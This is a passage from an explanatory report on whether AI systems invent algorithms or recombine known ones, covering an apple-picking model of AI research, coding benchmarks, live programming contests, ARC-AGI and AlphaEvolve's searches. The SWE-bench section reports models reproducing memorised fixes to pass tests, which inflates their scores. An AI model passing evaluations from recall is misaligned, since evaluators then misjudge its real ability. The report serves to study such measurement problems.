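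Some discussions of research also support this view. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to speed up narrow work, such as making existing AI systems more efficient, but not to produce broad, self-sustaining progress. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, note that "experiments" in mathematics are cheap, fast and digital, while laboratory researchers have to wait for cells to grow. Anthropic (2026) highlights a further difficulty raised by the mathematicians behind a test called First Proof, which is that most research consists of working out what the question is. An evaluator can't help until someone has done that, which was also the complaint about BACON.

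Easy testing matters less if a model can predict which ideas will work. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares innovation to a search for the best point in a hidden landscape. If the heights are random, AI can't help, because the only way to learn anything is to test another point. If the landscape has a pattern, a model that has learned it can skip most of the tests. The dispute over verifiability is therefore partly about how well a model can judge ideas before anyone tests them.

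### The apple-picking model

Even where scoring is cheap, an agent may soon run out of ideas. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both at METR, set out a simple mathematical model of this in Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. The possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, slowly. An agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low ones, which make up a fraction λ of the total. If *H* is the money spent on people, *A* the money spent on agents, and *h* and *a* the rates at which each finds apples, then

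apples remaining = λ·e^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − λ)·e^(−*hH*)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. Take one week of an expert's pay as the unit of money, and suppose that *h* = 0.05, *a* = 1 and λ = 0.2. These numbers are only an illustration. Starting from a full tree, the equation gives:

| Budget, in weeks of expert pay | Expert alone picks | Agent alone picks |
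|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| 4.4 | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| 8.8 | 35.6% | 20.0% |

The agent is well ahead of the expert after a week's spending, and the two are level after about a month's. With twice that budget, a second expert nearly doubles the improvements found, but a second agent adds almost nothing because it searches for the same easy improvements that the first has already found. Cunningham and Shetty give only loose estimates for March 2026, valuing an agent's improvements at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

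The result also depends on who has worked on the tree before. If experts have already put in 20 weeks, about 37% of the apples remain, and a fifth of those are still low, because people pick at all heights. With another 4.4 weeks' pay, an agent or an expert would each pick about 7% of the original apples, which is fewer than the agent would have picked on a full tree. If instead an agent has already spent 4.4 weeks' pay on a full tree, a second agent with the same budget would find less than 0.3% of the apples, while an expert would find almost 16%. The same agent can therefore look as good as an expert on an algorithm that only people have improved, and nearly useless on one that other agents have worked on.

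A sensible buyer starts with the agent and switches to people when the next dollar would find more apples if it went to them. This happens when

*A* = (1/*a*) · ln[λ(*a* − *h*) / ((1 − λ)*h*)]

which is about 1.6 weeks' pay in the example. By then the agent has found 16% of the apples, which would have taken an expert about 3.4 weeks. People then carry on at their old rate, picking about 5% of what remains each week. The agent gives a one-time jump and does not make later progress any faster. When a new generation of models raises λ from 0.2 to 0.3, a fresh band of apples comes within reach, and there is another jump and another plateau. More familiar economic models, in which AI multiplies researchers' productivity or replaces them outright, predict a lasting acceleration instead.

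Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this, because new models arrive often and human discoveries open up new work for agents. In another version of the model, the apples are improvements to AI itself, so picking them raises the next generation's reach. The process sustains itself if a small increase in reach exposes enough new apples to produce a larger increase in the next generation. If the apples are too sparse, it stalls without human help.

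The basic model doesn't include an evaluator, but it is easy to combine with the verifiability argument. Cunningham and Shetty think agents will find few low apples in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive, and more in prompts and scaffolds, which are cheap to test. One weakness is that they define a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so any success can be counted as one after the fact. The model's testable predictions are that returns flatten and that a second agent adds little.

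The early evidence fits diminishing returns better than a hard plateau. In METR's earlier results, Toby Ord saw agents' performance stall as spending rose, while human costs rose roughly in line with the length of the task. When METR (2026) ran agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, the budget at which people became better value than agents ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. But the newer models still gained a similar amount from each doubling of the budget, well into the thousands of dollars. The Decoder noted that METR did not test the models released just after these. One of them, Claude Fable 5, worked on another version of the contest in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Its progress slowed after the first day but did not stop, with the score falling from 3,290 to 3,010 in a day and to 2,726 in just under nine days. Lower scores are better, and the human record is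 2,600.

### What would count against each view

The recombination view would be seriously weakened if a model produced a structural change that was absent from its training data and that experts could not break down into known methods. But every program breaks down into known operations if examined closely enough, so a fair test would have experts judge AI designs and respected human designs by the same standard, without knowing which is which. If they found known parts equally often in both, recombination would not distinguish models from human designers.

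The view that models can invent would be less plausible if people kept finding their "new" designs in older literature, or if large searches with accurate evaluators kept producing better settings but rarely a new structure. A single failed search is weak evidence against it, since the model might have needed more attempts.

The best evidence against the view that AI systems invent only where results are easy to score would be designs that experts preferred to human ones on tasks with no score to improve. The apple-picking model could also fail on tasks that do have a score. If a second agent regularly added as much as the first, or agents beat people at every budget, progress would not plateau as the model predicts.

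The three views part on these points:

- **Unfamiliar problems.** If models only recombine, their success should collapse when a problem has no close precedent. If they can invent, more attempts should make up much of the difference. On the third view, it matters more whether the problem has a good automatic check.
- **The depth of successful changes.** Sceptics expect tuning and borrowed components from a search, and the other two camps expect some new structures as well.
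- **Credit.** They disagree about whether a new algorithm belongs to the model, to the search or to the people who wrote the evaluator.
- **Work without a score.** Believers in invention expect models to improve here too, if more slowly. The verifiability argument predicts a persistent gap, and sceptics expect competent assembly of known methods at best.
- **Returns to spending.** The apple-picking model predicts a plateau until a better model arrives. Someone who thinks models can invent has no reason to expect a fixed ceiling, although each new idea may cost more than the last.

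## Do models solve programming problems whose answers they could not have seen?

If models only recombine what they have seen, they should struggle with programming problems that have no close precedent. This can be tested with problems whose answers were missing from the training data. Such tests are a form of program synthesis, which means producing a program from a description of what it should do or from examples of its inputs and outputs. The model reads the description and perhaps a few examples, then writes a program. An evaluator runs the program on hidden inputs, usually within limits on time and memory, and counts the problem as solved only if every output is right.

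Hidden inputs catch a program that handles only the visible examples, but not a correct program that the model has memorized. Test designers have five main ways to rule this out:

| Method | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from after the training data ends | Remembering the solution to that problem | An older problem may be almost the same |
| Private test sets | Training on the test's own answers | Developers can train on similar problems, and private ones can leak |
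| Altered versions of known problems | Repeating a memorized answer unchanged | A small edit to the memorized answer may be enough |
| New or obscure programming languages | Copying code | The model can solve the problem in Python and translate |
| Abstract puzzles | Looking up an answer in subject knowledge | Puzzles in one series share a format, so practice helps |

None of these methods stops a model from applying a familiar technique to an unfamiliar problem. Programmers do this routinely, and it goes beyond recall, but it doesn't require a new design.

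### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected problems from three programming websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded when each one appeared, so they could compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data ended. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems from after about August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on problems from after late 2023. Several other models showed no drop at those dates, so it is more likely that the affected models had trained on many of the older problems than that the newer problems were harder.

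All of these models are long obsolete, but the comparison is still a useful warning about old test scores. However, a problem's publication date doesn't show how original it is. A 2026 problem about finding the cheapest route through a city may only be a reworded version of one from 2015.

### Remembered fixes in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on repairs to real software. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix. Its own fix passes if certain tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check the problems and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

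*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, treats the benchmark as a reliable guide to coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that. The issues, their fixes and the projects' release notes are all public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, returned the corrected line of code and its line number.

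A model that can recite a fix when questioned may still have worked it out during the test. Problems that are nearly impossible to solve without inside information give better evidence of recall, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, which involved the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a new option called `edit_only` that the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the option had probably arrived in Django 4.1 or 4.2, so it added it.

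OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix without a function of that name fails. This flaw is worse than ordinary noise for judging whether models produce new designs, because it favours remembered solutions over original ones.

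OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Its checks had found less memorization on that test, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

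Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests hardly check the requested feature. Excluding those, the more lenient of OpenAI's two reviews still found that about 23% of tasks have faults that can make a correct solution fail, such as requirements that the description never mentions. If nobody could pass such a task without inside information, the highest honest score would be about 77%. So either the leading model guessed or remembered some of what the descriptions left out, or a fair number of the faults still let a correct solution pass.

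### Live contests

A live programming contest avoids most of these difficulties. The jury writes new problems and keeps them secret until the start, so there are no public solutions to memorise. Organisers can also require AI systems to work without the internet.

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams had five hours to solve twelve algorithmic problems. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI's system solved all twelve, eleven on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth, while the best human team solved eleven. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, which would have put it second. Willison (2025) confirmed with an OpenAI researcher that the company's models could run code during the contest but had no internet access.

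The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo bring together a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers, and the algorithm division is known for problems that need a lot of thought but little code. In 2025, OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system without internet access solved all five problems the next year. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists their values as 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, so the system scored the full 8,300. The best human scored 4,300, and there were two problems that no human finalist solved.

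The system had usually solved earlier contests in under an hour, but two hours into this one, it had made several failed attempts at the last two problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later still. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that both were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before. A memorized solution should come out quickly or not at all, so success after hours of failure looks much more like working out a solution than recalling one. Przemysław Dębiak, a leading competitor who goes by Psyho, also noticed the change, and said that earlier systems either found a solution quickly or were helpless.

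*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives a better idea of where this skill comes from. A small model from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 130 points out of 600 on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. After training on 22,000 old contest problems, it scored 291. When it could also generate many solutions, evaluate them and refine them, it scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

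The 2025 problems were already public by then, so the IOI of August 2026 was the stronger test. A larger system competed under the same time limits, internet restrictions and submission rules as the contestants and scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human. It cannot have memorized solutions to those problems. However, practice on old contest problems, which is also how human champions train, more than doubled the small model's score, so these systems probably owe much of their ability on new problems to a large stock of contest techniques.

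### One contest problem taken apart

Gemini solved an unseen problem, Problem C at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, that no university team solved. In the problem, liquid flows from a source through a network of ducts into several reservoirs. Each duct can be closed, fully open or open by any amount in between, so there are infinitely many possible settings. The program has to find the settings that fill all the reservoirs as soon as possible.

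A version with two equally large reservoirs, A and B, is enough to show the method. Suppose that 6 litres a minute arrive if all the liquid goes to A, 12 if it all goes to B, and that any split between them is possible. The job finishes when the slower reservoir is full, so the aim is to make the smaller of the two inflows as large as possible. The solution uses three ideas:

1. **Priorities.** Give A a priority *w* between 0 and 1, and B the remainder, 1 − *w*. Then solve an easier problem: maximise *w* × (inflow to A) + (1 − *w*) × (inflow to B). Here the best choice is to send everything to one reservoir, for a total of 6*w* or 12(1 − *w*), whichever is larger. In a real network, the program starts at the reservoirs and works backwards, calculating what a litre is worth at each junction from its value at the junctions below. This is dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s.
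2. **The minimax theorem.** A weighted average of two inflows is never less than the smaller one, so the best total for any *w* is at least as large as the answer. The theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that for some *w* the two are equal. The answer is therefore the lowest of all these best totals.
3. **Ternary search.** Plotted against *w*, the best total has the shape of a bowl. To find the bottom, the program compares two values of *w*, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats.

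The best total is 6 when *w* = 0.5, 4.8 when *w* = 0.8, and 4 at its lowest, when *w* = 2/3. Sending two-thirds of the liquid to A and one-third to B does give each reservoir 4 litres a minute. More reservoirs require more priorities, so Gemini put one ternary search inside another.

Gemini had no published solution to copy, so it had to choose and combine these three ideas itself. Every strong team at the finals knew dynamic programming and ternary search, but no team combined the three ideas in five hours. In Boden's terms, Gemini's solution is a good combination, probably one new to the model.

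But all three parts are in textbooks, and so is the step that joins the first two, since optimisation courses teach students to replace a "make the smallest as large as possible" goal with a set of weights. Problem C is therefore consistent with the recombination view and could even illustrate it, because the program is complete, correct and quite surprising but contains no method anyone would call new.

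### Contests with no perfect answer

AtCoder also holds heuristic contests, in which competitors write programs for a task that nobody can solve perfectly, such as a very large scheduling problem. The best score wins. Heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that Dębiak narrowly beat a model OpenAI had adapted for the event at the 2025 finals. The model led for most of the ten hours and finished second. ALE-Agent, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, later won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people, using computing that cost $1,300.

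At the 2026 finals, the organisers chose a problem they thought would favour humans. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won by so much that Dębiak guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to catch up. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), competitors had two days to work on one problem and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. The final ranking used fresh inputs, so overfitting to the public scores did not help.

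These contests are better evidence about design than the others, because the jury has no ideal solution and the winning program may outperform anything written before. Still, competitors usually adapt a few general search methods, such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and accepts harmful changes less often over time. A win could come from a new way of representing the problem or from a well-known search with faster code and better settings, and the score alone does not distinguish between the two.

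### New languages, old algorithms

Another way to keep a model from relying on memorized programs is to make it write in a language it has hardly seen. Some tests use deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck, which has eight single-character commands. Programs in these languages are rare on the internet, but a model may still have seen some. Using a language invented for the test, such as the one Sun and colleagues made up for their *Manufactoria* puzzles, reduces this risk.

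One of their puzzles uses an unfamiliar language but can be solved with a well-known algorithm. The factory has to accept tapes that contain the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. It has no variables, so the robot's position has to record how much of the sequence it has just read. Suppose the last two colours were green. A red moves the robot one stage forward. Another green leaves it where it is, because the last two colours are still green. A blue sends it back to the start. This is a string-matching automaton, which computer scientists have used to search text since the 1970s. A model that solves the puzzle has learned a new language, but it may well have reused an algorithm it already knew.

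Failure is just as hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues' model solved none of these puzzles before reinforcement learning, but it might have known how to match a sequence and been unable to write a valid factory in the puzzles' language. A fairer test would check separately whether the model can follow the language's rules, for example by asking it to predict what a given program does. If the model understands the language but still can't solve the problem, it probably doesn't know the method.

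### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, go furthest in removing anything a model could have read about. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule is in effect a short program, so finding it is program synthesis from examples.

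The winning entry in the 2025 annual competition solved 24% of the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the tests. In December 2026, the winner solved 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A model with only 76 million parameters and no earlier training scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It had no broad knowledge to draw on, so its result suggests that some of the skill comes from practice with this kind of puzzle, which is possible even when the test tasks are hidden.

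ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means the system finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize (2026) keeps a set of games hidden so that nobody can memorize them. For these hidden games, the first two scores below come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal.

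| Month (2026) | Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes a model writes. In the last column, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. Much of the apparent inability to cope with new situations was therefore due to lost reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found this with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six with the two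 memory settings on. The scores of under 1% in March did not prove that models can't handle novelty.

Several of the successful systems write software as they play. Zeng and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. Models using this method reached about 99% on the public games. ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for the combat rules, one for the guards' patrols, and one to compare its predictions with the screen.

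Nobody had told Astra the rules of this game, so it had to choose which programs to write and how to divide up the work, which is software design on a small scale. But the parts, a simulator and a route search, are standard, and the games are simpler than most software. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

### New to the model, known to the jury

Recall alone can no longer explain how models program in general. A system that could only reproduce stored solutions would have scored close to zero at the IOI or in Tokyo. But recall still inflates the same models' scores wherever the answers are public, as in SWE-bench. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a set of 134 long tasks with hidden judging, assumes that agents usually solve short tasks from memory, so it gives them at least 12 hours on each task. Agents did better when they kept working from their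 accumulated experience than when they repeatedly started afresh. Repeated draws from a fixed store of answers would not produce that difference.

These results are compatible with the more serious versions of the recombination view. Mappouras never denied that models apply known methods to new cases, and contest problems are designed to be solved by combining known methods in unusual ways. Even Clark, who is optimistic about automating AI research, finds it hard to say whether AI's wins over people in engineering and science come from inventiveness or from a mastery of rote learning. The contests also don't settle whether models can invent in general or only where results are easy to score, because every contest has an automatic judge.

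A contest with exact answers also can't show that a design is new to the world. The jury must solve each problem before setting it, to know the correct outputs and to be sure that a fast enough program exists, so at least one person has a solution before any model starts. A model might find a different and better algorithm than the jury's, but the scoring would not show this, because it depends only on the outputs and the running time. Somebody would have to read the program and compare it with the literature.

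ARC Prize plans to target what it calls the invention gap with its next test, ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks will require new ideas and not just known ones. It hopes to launch the test in early 2027. If the designers already know the answer to a task, the idea is not new to the world. Otherwise, they need another way to recognise a good answer. Heuristic contests and evolutionary searches do this by scoring programs on tasks where nobody knows the best answer.

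## When a search by AI beats the best known program, what has changed in the program?

When an evolutionary search sets a record, the winning program may contain a new algorithm or an old algorithm with better constants. To tell these apart, researchers have examined the winning programs and the edits that led to them.

### The loop, and what people put into it

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent works:

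1. A person writes a seed program, which has to run but can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change.
2. The system picks a program from its pool and puts it into a prompt, along with some other programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits. Each edit consists of a passage from the program and the text that should replace it.
4. An evaluator runs the edited program, first on easy tests and then, if it does well, on harder ones.
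5. The program joins the pool with its score. Later prompts favour high scorers, but the pool also keeps programs of different kinds, so that the search doesn't commit to one approach too early.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, often thousands of times.

People supply the seed and the evaluator, and they can add hints or research papers to the prompt. They also decide what kind of program to evolve. To pack circles into a square, for example, the program could list the positions, calculate them from a formula, or search for them for a fixed time. AlphaEvolve often uses search, with the language model writing a program that then tries a huge number of candidates using little compute. Both the search program and what it finds can then be new, and one may be much more original than the other.

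The first well-known system of this kind was FunSearch. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) call its results the first discoveries made with a language model on hard open problems in science or mathematics. One such problem was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. In some settings FunSearch found larger sets than anyone had before, the biggest increase in 20 years. It also wrote bin-packing rules that needed fewer bins than the established rules. People helped during this work as well as before it. They noticed symmetries in some high-scoring programs, used them to refine the problem they gave FunSearch, and got better results.

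FunSearch could change only one Python function, up to 10 or 20 lines long, and it needed millions of outputs from a small model. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, can change hundreds of lines in any language and needs only thousands of outputs. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny. In a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The largest known number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593.

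### Forty-eight multiplications instead of 49

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is about multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used in computer graphics and neural networks. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method multiplies sums of entries, such as (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂), then adds and subtracts the seven products to get the answer.

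Strassen's method also works when the entries of the 2×2 matrices are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so the method needs seven block products with seven multiplications each, or 49 in total. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that needs 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the saving compounds. If a scheme multiplies 4×4 matrices with *R* multiplications, applying it to blocks within blocks *k* times handles matrices of size *n* = 4^*k* with

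*R*^*k* = *n*^(log₄ *R*) multiplications.

The exponent falls from log₄ 49, about 2.807, to log₄ 48, about 2.792. For matrices of size 4,096 (4^6), the ordinary method takes 68.7 billion multiplications, and Strassen's method takes 49^6, or 13.8 billion. The new scheme takes 48^6, or 12.2 billion, about 12% fewer than Strassen's.

Schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues point out that nobody can apply them recursively. The schemes rely on *a* × *b* equaling *b* × *a*, which is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks.

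Structure and constants are hard to separate in the new scheme. Each of its 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A by a weighted sum of the 16 entries of B, and then contributes to the 16 entries of the answer, again with weights. The scheme is therefore a list of 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights in a template that Strassen's method also fits. The weights determine which operations the algorithm performs, because a weight of zero removes an entry from a sum. So although finding the weights looks like tuning, hardly anyone would deny that the result is a different algorithm from Strassen's. In Boden's terms it is exploration, since the template always allowed it.

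### How the search program changed

AlphaEvolve did not write down the 2,304 weights itself. It evolved a program that looks for them by gradient descent, which means adjusting all the weights a little at a time to reduce an error. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the starting point as "a minimal code skeleton", but that skeleton already contained a complete standard method: a way to choose starting weights, a measure of the error, and a popular optimizer called Adam. Fifteen successful edits later, the program differed in these ways:

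- AdamW, a well-known variant of Adam, had replaced it, and the starting weights were smaller.
- The program added random noise to the weights, to their adjustments and to the target, and sometimes swapped in random values when it measured the error.
- A limit on the size of the weights tightened and loosened in cycles.
- New penalties discouraged very large weights and weights far from a whole or half number.
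- The program tried out different values for 13 settings instead of two.

Most of these changes are structural, because they add components that the seed didn't have. But anyone who trains neural networks would recognise nearly all of them. One of them, a penalty on the distance of weights from whole or half numbers, came partly from the researchers. Their evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest such number, and their prompt asked for solutions close to whole numbers. The search program is a skilful recombination of known tricks, and the multiplication scheme it found is more original.

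### Earlier and rival schemes

The scheme may not have been entirely new. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) credit AlphaEvolve with the discovery in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, but they mention in a footnote that a similar result had been announced in an earlier work. They don't explain how similar it was.

Dumas and colleagues also found that the scheme doesn't need complex numbers. If U, V and W are invertible matrices, one can multiply U⁻¹AV by V⁻¹BW instead of A by B. The V and V⁻¹ cancel, leaving U⁻¹(AB)W, from which AB is easy to recover. Every choice of U, V and W therefore turns one scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. They found a choice that turns all of AlphaEvolve's weights into ordinary fractions. In arithmetic with only two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0, an earlier DeepMind system called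 AlphaTensor had already found a scheme with 47 multiplications.

Counting only multiplications also overstates the scheme's advantage. A version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) needs 204 other operations, mostly additions, so one 4×4 product takes 252 operations. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. The new scheme saves work only when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them.

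AlphaEvolve's other matrix results were more mixed. It tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts 14 new records and 38 ties. The record for 3×3 matrices is still 23 multiplications.

An exponent of 2.792 is also far from the best in theory. Mathematicians have proved that much lower exponents are possible, although the methods are useless at any practical size. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Unusually, they report how much of the improvement came from people and how much from the search. The researchers first reorganised the optimization problem so that it could run in parallel with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and wrote a new optimizer for it. These changes lowered the bound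 by about 0.000097, or about 60% of the final improvement. AlphaEvolve then edited the optimizer, which brought the total to about 0.000162. The search worked within a mathematical method that people had developed over decades, and Dupont and colleagues think that larger improvements will probably need new mathematical ideas.

### What winning programs contain

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, 2025) reports a broader test of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The researchers say that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. AlphaEvolve's advantage was scale, since setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

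In its "search mode," AlphaEvolve evolves programs that each try to improve the best object found so far. The final result often comes from a chain of these programs, starting with ones that search broadly and ending with ones that make small refinements. People find these programs hard to interpret, so the useful discovery is usually the object the programs find.

In generalizer mode, the program has to work for any size *n*, and its score depends on how well it does across a range of sizes. A list of numbers that works only for *n* = 11 is not enough. This mode was harder, but it led to some of the team's favourite results. For a problem about small sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Two other AI systems then worked on the proof: Deep Think proved that the construction was correct, and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that a computer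 could check. A program like this is much closer to a new algorithm than a polished list of coordinates is.

Kohli's comparison of AlphaEvolve with FunSearch left open whether a better model needs fewer attempts, and the study also has better evidence on this. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record for less money. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. So the results depended on the model as well as on the evaluator. Combining cheap and expensive models sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones.

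Even when the result is new, the winning program may contain hardly any algorithm. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest number of cells one can fill in a grid without filling all nine cells where any three rows cross any three columns. For an 11 by 21 grid, their search filled 116 cells. Mathematicians had already proved that 117 was impossible, so 116 is the exact answer. The search also settled two other grid sizes, and each size cost less than $30.

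The researchers printed the seven programs that reached the proven maximum score for their grid, including four that matched values already known. Two of the seven do little more than print a finished grid. Only the other five contain a method that someone could try on another size. Two of these build the grid from patterns that shift from row to row, and three repeatedly remove some filled cells and then fill in as many as they can.

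### Nine kinds of edit

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* examines the whole search instead of just the winners. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, of which six are mathematical and ten come from AtCoder's heuristic contests. Five language models wrote the edits. Each run had 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs. One of the five models then labelled every edit with one or more of nine types:

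| Edit type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers or settings | How fast a search becomes less random |
| Local refinement | A detail inside an existing routine | A bonus in a scoring formula |
| Architectural change | A core part of the algorithm | A formula replaces a scan of many possible sizes |
| Composition | A new component joins the old ones | A search can now also swap two items |
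| Efficiency | Same result, less computing | A partial sort replaces a full one |
| Bug fix | A fault disappears | The program checks whether a step failed |
| Pruning | A component disappears | A final shake-up phase goes |
| Refactor | Layout, but not behaviour | A definition moves to an earlier line |
| External dependency | A software library comes or goes | The program starts using JAX, a numerical library |

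Tuning was the most common type of edit. Architectural changes were rarer, at 1,075 of roughly 10,500 edits, but each was more likely to help. The odds that an architectural change raised the score were 1.55 times the odds for other edits. If other edits helped 20% of the time, architectural changes would help about 28% of the time. The odds ratio was 1.61 for edits labeled efficiency and 3.58 for those labeled external dependencies.

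The figure for external dependencies is shaky because it is based on 104 edits and this was the only label on which the model and a human checker did not agree well. Overall, the two chose exactly the same labels for 74.5% of the 200 edits the human checked.

Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score for their run as among all edits, so the results don't show that tuning is useless. About two-thirds of edits had more than one label, and tuning often came with a new component. Plausibly, a new structure tends to help but needs good constants before it can beat a well-tuned older program.

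Much of the searching did not lead to the best program. In runs of 100 rounds, the median number of steps from the seed to the best program was six for the mathematical tasks and four for the contest problems. Edits also restored deleted code. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added were lines that earlier edits had deleted from the same line of descent. One run changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored it a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs.

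The 30% figure probably overstates exact repetition. The researchers describe these lines as identical, but according to an appendix, the rate also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that match except for their numbers. How the model writes its edits also seems to matter. On one contest problem, when one model edited passages, 20% of its changed lines only altered numbers in old code, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time.

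### Replays and hidden tests

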